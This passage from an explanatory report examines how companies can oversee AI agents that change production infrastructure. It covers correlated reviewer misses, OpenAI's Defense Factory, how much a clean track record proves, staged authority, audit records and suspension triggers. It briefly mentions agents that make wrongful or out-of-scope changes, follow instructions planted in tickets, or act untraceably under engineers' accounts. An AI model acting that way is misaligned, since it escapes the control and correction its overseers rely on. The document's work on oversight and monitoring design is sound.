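If two reviewers each miss 20 of 100 bad changes, about four get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but all 20 do when they miss the same changes. In Anthropic's data, even a model and people missed many of the same commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, so combining the two would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. People might pay closer attention, though, if they saw only the few commands that had passed the classifier.

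Two models may share even more mistakes. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on short functions with one planted bug each. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how much specialist knowledge the bug required and which company's model did the review. In all five runs on a function that interpolates rates, the model flagged the same irrelevant issue and marked the code correct, so five approvals would have been no better evidence than one. A model from another company might catch some of these errors, but not a conflict with a decision that nobody wrote down.

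The second model's setup also matters. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) found in tests on security alerts that a model reviewing its own conclusion in the same conversation could add new errors. A system with a separate reviewing context and stricter evidence requirements cut missed attacks from 40.4% to 3.1%, though the separate context may explain only part of that gain.

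A company should read the reviewing model's comments as well as its verdict. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Anthropic's small Haiku model accepted 28 wrong patches in one setting, even though 16 of those reviews described the defect. A fixed rule that held back any change with an unresolved comment would have stopped those 16 patches, but it would also have delayed some good changes.

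*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which AI reviews redirected expert developers' attention. The developers found more minor problems, but they did not find a greater number of serious ones or save time. One remedy is for reviewers to record their own judgement before seeing the model's, since people who decide first rely less on wrong advice.

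### What imperfect review still does

Supporters of human approval can reply that catching mistakes is only part of its purpose. An employee who wants to publish customer data for a bad reason may hesitate if a colleague has to see the request. Review also records who reviewed the request and when, which helps investigators later. And it slows a malfunctioning agent, because a person who spends three minutes on each request can approve at most 20 an hour.

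For changes that people request, deterrence is the strongest of these arguments, but it does little to prevent an agent's mistakes. The approval record is useful only if it shows what the reviewer saw. An hourly cap on changes slows a faulty agent more reliably than a tired reviewer does, and it lets the agent close the first few accidental exposures without waiting for approval.

Despite its results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That advice makes sense if reviewers get few such requests and each one shows what the change would do. Review would achieve much less if a request to delete a database were the reviewer's 180th prompt of the day.

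## What evidence would justify giving an agent more authority?

An agent's record can justify giving it more authority for the kind of action the record covers, as long as the company counted the agent's mistakes properly and could withstand another. OpenAI and Amazon's Kiro team have both described how they came to rely on agents for security or operations work, but neither published the counts needed to judge how reliable its agents are.

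### OpenAI's Defense Factory

In September 2026, OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* introduced the Defense Factory, a system of agents that looks for security flaws in OpenAI's own systems and fixes them. It grew out of an emergency effort in which more than 250 people worked across over 100 service areas. The system runs as a loop:

1. Agents combine cloud records, deployment settings and ownership data into an inventory that connects exposed endpoints to their code and owners.
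2. They scan the code, explore possible attack paths and add flaws from existing reports.
3. They try to reproduce each suspected flaw in an isolated copy of the software, which the system creates for that run and then discards.
4. They assign each confirmed flaw to a named owner.
5. They write a patch and test it. After a person has reviewed the patch and someone has deployed it, a further check tests the running system.

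Agents record what they learn about each system in a shared file, so the next pass doesn't start from nothing.

OpenAI began with small batches that people reviewed, and removed manual steps as the results improved. It handled increases in the agents' workload separately from decisions about what they could change. For example, an agent that sorts a thousand findings instead of fifty does more work but has no more power over live systems.

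The agents' first severity labels were too broad and varied with the wording of their instructions. OpenAI responded by saving each version of the instructions, recording the priority that reviewers expected and their reasons, and running repeatable tests. It also stopped routing findings to teams until the agents got better at recognising duplicates.

Follow-up checks then showed that fixes people had merged were not always running across OpenAI's systems. After a small trial, OpenAI expanded these checks and let them comment on confirmed fixes, but it kept automatic reopening of issues switched off. If a deployment takes two days, a check on the first day will still find the flaw and could reopen an issue whose fix is on its way. OpenAI withheld permission to reopen issues until it could account for these delays, even though reopening an issue does little harm compared with closing a bucket.

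The same delay between merging a fix and deploying it could distort a remediation agent's record. If the retailer counted the API's correction as a success when a colleague merged it, the record would show a success a day before the correction was deployed. The retailer should count the correction only after retesting the live API.

### What OpenAI's figures measure

OpenAI's results are self-reported, mostly lack denominators, and concern vulnerabilities in general, not only exposures.

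| What OpenAI reports | What the figure leaves open |
|---|---|
| 37% of findings were duplicates | How many duplicates the agents missed, or merged by mistake |
| 19.5% of findings were reproduced at runtime | How many of the others were false and how many the agents couldn't test |
| 0.81% false positives after runtime validation | How many findings this covers, and who judged them |
| 90.6% of ownership assignments were accepted | Whether the owner then fixed the flaw |
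| 0.53% of fixes were rolled back | How many fixes broke nothing but left the flaw in place |

The missing denominators make a large difference. One false positive among 124 findings gives 0.81%, and so do ten among 1,235. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 3.8% in the first case and about 1.4% in the second.

A later OpenAI project did publish counts. *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that agents reproduced 1,724 of 2,308 suspected flaws in the Linux kernel, or 75%. The Linux work used an unreleased model on different software, so the gap between 75% and 19.5% doesn't show which system worked better. A rate from one setting may predict little about the rate in another.

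Runtime validation would also help less with exposures than with software flaws, because an anonymous request would "reproduce" the intended exposures too.

### An agent that investigates outages

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how the Kiro team investigates alarms with its own tool, which was also involved in the Cost Explorer dispute. The team runs the service that carries Kiro users' requests to AI models. When an alarm went off at 2:33 one Sunday morning, the agent posted a diagnosis, the evidence for it and a recommended next step in less than 14 minutes. The engineer on call read the post and chose what to do by typing one sentence.

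The agent has read-only access to the team's AWS accounts, so it can't use that access to restart a server or delete anything. Across all its tools, 96.9% of its calls only read information, and the rest presumably include posting to tickets. That percentage is a poor measure of risk, because one harmful change among a thousand reads could still cause an outage.

The team trusts the agent largely because they can check its work. Each of the agent's claims links to the query that produced it. For ambiguous judgements, the system asks models from three providers and gathers more evidence if their answers disagree. When an engineer corrects the agent, the system stores the correction and supplies it to every later session. After unfamiliar incidents, the agent also drafts playbooks, and engineers review them.

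Somarouthu mentions "hundreds of corrections against thousands of completed runs" but doesn't say how often the diagnoses were right. That could mean anything from about one correction in 45 runs to almost one in two. Storing corrections is also risky, because a mistaken lesson reaches every later session. At one point, the team's system for capturing lessons accepted whatever text was pending.

Better results after a company adopts an agent may also have other causes. TechTarget's *Datadog shops* reports that the game publisher Krafton cut its average repair time from 53.5 minutes to 10.3. Krafton engineer Junghun Kim credits the response platform people had built, "not some sort of AI magic". Krafton uses AI only to assist its staff for now, because a wrong action in an incident could be hard to roll back.

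### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an agent has the same unknown chance p of making a mistake on each action, and its mistakes are independent. The chance that it completes n actions without a mistake is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest plausible p after a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is approximately p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The last column of the table assumes ten actions a week.

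| Actions without a mistake | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 2 weeks |
| 300 | 1% | 30 weeks |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | almost 6 years |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or one in 10,000 | 58 years |

How long a record the company needs depends on what mistakes and delays cost. With the earlier hypothetical costs and a six-hour review, closing the invoices bucket before the review was cheaper if at least 77% of such closures were right. Twelve correct closures in a row would be enough to show that with 95% confidence. For resources like the website-images bucket, where more than 99% of closures would have to be right, the company would need about 400 in a row. A cautious retailer would want more than twelve even for buckets like the invoices one, since its cost estimates may be wrong and twelve buckets can't represent every kind it owns.

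Irreversible actions need far longer track records. If a wrongful closure costs $40,000, an agent with a 1% failure rate causes an average loss of $400 per action. If deleting the wrong database costs $10 million, the same failure rate causes an average loss of $100,000 per action. Reducing that to $400 would require a failure rate of one in 25,000, and demonstrating that rate would take about 75,000 deletions without a failure. The company would also have to let the agent delete databases to build this record, and the agent's first failure might cause the $10 million loss.

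Thousands of correct bucket closures wouldn't show that an agent can be trusted to delete data, because deletion requires different judgement. It is more practical to replace deletion by the agent with a reversible step. The agent could propose retiring a database, the company could cut off access for three months to see whether anyone complains, and a person could then delete it.

### What to count

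The formula works only if the company notices the mistakes. If people notice a share d of wrongful closures, the bound after n closures with no known mistakes becomes 3/(d·n). With 300 such closures and only half of all mistakes noticed, the failure rate could be as high as 2%. Some complaints also take months to arrive, so recent closures shouldn't count yet.

The company also has to choose which error rate to measure. After 300 correct closures with no mistakes, at most about 1% of the agent's closures are likely to be wrong. If the agent has instead correctly left 300 intentionally public resources open, the 1% limit applies to the share of such resources it would close by mistake. In the earlier example of 1,000 public resources, mistakenly closing 1% of the intentionally public ones made 20% of closures wrong, because most of the resources were public on purpose.

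A reviewer or a permission limit can also make the agent's record look better than its judgement. If the agent closed 300 resources harmlessly but reviewers rejected 15 other bad proposals, the clean record is partly due to the reviewers. Before removing them, the company should count those 15 proposals as the agent's mistakes, along with any requests that the small program in front of the cloud account refused.

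Duplicate runs also distort the count. LegalZoom, an online legal services company, found that restarts made its incident agent investigate one incident several times, without information from the earlier runs. The agent posted conflicting resolutions and opened duplicate pull requests. Counting each run separately would have made one incident look like several cases. The agent now searches for earlier work first, and LegalZoom guards against simultaneous runs.

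### When an old record stops applying

An agent's record comes from a particular model, with particular instructions and permissions, working on particular systems. The Kiro team can change the model by changing one parameter, but a new model may fail on cases the old one handled well, even if it makes fewer mistakes overall. Smaller changes matter too. In Davineni's tests, a limit on output length ruined one model's edits.

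New permissions allow mistakes that were impossible before. An agent that has only blocked buckets has no track record of choosing which firewall rules to remove. A new environment changes the cases the agent has to judge. If the retailer buys a competitor that kept few approval records, an agent used to the retailer's fuller records might close dozens of buckets that the competitor needs to keep public.

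After each change of model, the retailer can test the new model on evidence saved from past cases, without write access, perhaps in a day instead of another 30 weeks. But the new model may need information that nobody saved, and engineers may have adjusted its instructions to suit those same cases. The retailer should therefore hide some cases from its engineers and have people approve the new model's first live actions.

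### Four stages of authority

A company can extend an agent's authority in stages, collecting the evidence for each stage during the one before. This is one way the retailer could do it:

| Stage | What the agent may do | What the retailer measures |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Investigate and record a verdict, which the people deciding the case don't see | Intended exposures it would have closed, accidental ones it would have left open, and searches that failed |
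| Propose | Open pull requests and ask people to approve closures | Proposals that people reject or change, fixes that pass a retest after deployment, and services that break |
| Act on one class of reversible change | Block public access to single buckets that hold customer data and have no approval record | Wrongful closures, the time taken to notice and undo them, and exposures it missed |
| Widen | Act on one more class, such as firewall rules that open administrative ports | The same things, counted separately for the new class |

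In the first stage, people decide without seeing the agent's verdict, so it can't influence the decisions it will be compared with. Those decisions can also be wrong, so someone should investigate disagreements before counting them against the agent. In the second stage, reviewers see the agent's proposal and may approve it out of habit. A second person should therefore judge a sample of the cases without seeing the proposal.

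Snowflake, a data company, has an agent at the second stage. It investigates failures in the company's internal data pipelines and opens a tested pull request in under 16 minutes on average, and a person decides what ships. Snowflake reports that hundreds of these pull requests were merged, but not how many were rejected. It would need to know that number before letting the agent merge its own work.

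OpenAI's *defense factory playbook* suggests measuring whether deployed fixes close exposures faster without breaking services, where findings stall before they reach someone who can fix them, and whether the system can grow without a proportional increase in human effort and cost. These measures show whether the agent is useful, but a company could score well on all of them even if the agent left some exposures open. The company therefore also has to look for exposures that remain open.

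Brockman recommends a similar path for security alerts. An agent first reviews old, resolved alerts with read-only access while a person makes every decision. It then moves on to advice on pull requests, live alerts and finally the automatic dismissal of narrowly defined false positives. Dismissing an exposure alert can be riskier than it sounds. Somebody will probably complain if the agent wrongly blocks a bucket, but if it wrongly dismisses an alert about the invoices bucket, customers' records stay public and nobody is looking into it. The retailer should have people recheck a random sample of dismissed alerts, and the 3/n rule applies to that sample too.

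An agent's authority should expand one class of resource at a time, because success with buckets is weak evidence that it can handle databases. *Introducing Guardrails* (Asan, 2026) describes a product from the monitoring company Edge Delta that extends an agent's autonomy one domain at a time and shows a preview before each step. Some resources may also need a permanent limit. The *agent graduation ladder*, part of the documentation for Agent Control Plane, a system that governs agents' requests, gives an example in which even the most trusted agent needs a person's approval to change groups of servers. The administrator sets that limit on the resource, so an agent's good record elsewhere can't remove it.

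### Who answers for the agent

Each agent needs a named owner who answers for its actions, reviews its record and can suspend it. The owner should also be responsible for exposures the agent leaves open, because an owner who is blamed only for outages has a reason to keep the agent idle. A second person should have to approve any increase in the agent's authority, because the owner may have built the agent and want it to succeed.

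Giving the agent its own identity, described earlier as a way to limit permissions, also lets the company track the agent's record. If the agent works under an engineer's account, the company can't count the agent's closures separately from the engineer's, and it can't suspend the agent without locking out the engineer.

Palo Alto Networks, which sells cloud security products, surveyed 2,800 security executives and practitioners in 10 countries for a report published in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions*, 40% of organisations, and 46% in the financial sector, had been unable to reconstruct what an AI agent did. It is unclear whether this happened once or happens regularly. The article also reports that 53% of engineers log agents' actions under their own identities or access tokens, and that 43% of organisations had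 found agents or automated workflows running without security approval in the past year, so some agents probably have no owner.

The same survey suggests that many companies would struggle to tell a merged fix from a deployed one. Only 33% could trace code from a developer's change to the running system across most of their production workloads.

Agents already have wide access. Riley (2026), in *Palo Alto Networks report finds organizations struggle to track and secure AI*, reports that 73% of respondents let agents modify code, pipeline settings or production environments. DQ Channels' *Palo Alto Networks report highlights sensitive data exposure as top AI risk* reports 89% for agents that can create or modify code, infrastructure or delivery workflows. Both figures include agents that only edit code, so neither shows how many companies let an agent change live systems.

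To reconstruct a closure, an investigator needs more than the cloud provider's log entry. The record should include:

- the finding that started the work, and the evidence the agent read
- the versions of the model and its instructions
- the rule or person that allowed the action, and what that person saw
- the settings before and after the change
- the result of the retest, and any later reversal

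AWS recommends logging who made each human decision, when and why. The agent's own explanation is worth keeping, but it is weaker evidence than the queries it ran. The retailer could test its records by picking a random closure each month and asking someone who wasn't involved to explain, from the records alone, why it happened.

### When to take authority away

The retailer should decide in advance which events reduce the agent's authority, because a team that has come to depend on the agent will find reasons to keep it running. Some events should end all its write access at once:

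- It changes something outside its permitted class, which means that a control has failed.
- It follows an instruction planted in a ticket, tag or comment.
- Its actions no longer appear in the logs, or nobody can reconstruct them.

An agent should go back to only proposing changes after events such as a switch to a new model, a failure in the search for approval records, or conflicting verdicts on a resource that hasn't changed. This restriction can be limited to one task. OpenAI, for example, paused the routing of findings because of duplicates, without stopping the whole project.

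A single wrongful closure is hard to judge, because even an agent with an acceptable 1% failure rate has a 63% chance of at least one mistake in 100 closures. A rule that suspended agents after any mistake would eventually suspend most good ones. If the retailer instead suspended an agent after three mistakes in 100 closures, an agent with a 1% failure rate would be suspended about 8% of the time, and one with a 5% rate about 88% of the time. The retailer should still investigate the first mistake, and a very costly one could justify suspension by itself.

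Suspension has to take effect quickly. Organisations in the Palo Alto survey took an average of 2.5 days to revoke or replace compromised developer credentials, keys or pipeline secrets. At five closures an hour, a faulty agent could close 300 resources in that time. The program that carries out the closures should therefore have an off switch that any engineer on call can use without asking the owner. Someone must take over the agent's queue, because accidental exposures will keep appearing while the agent is suspended.
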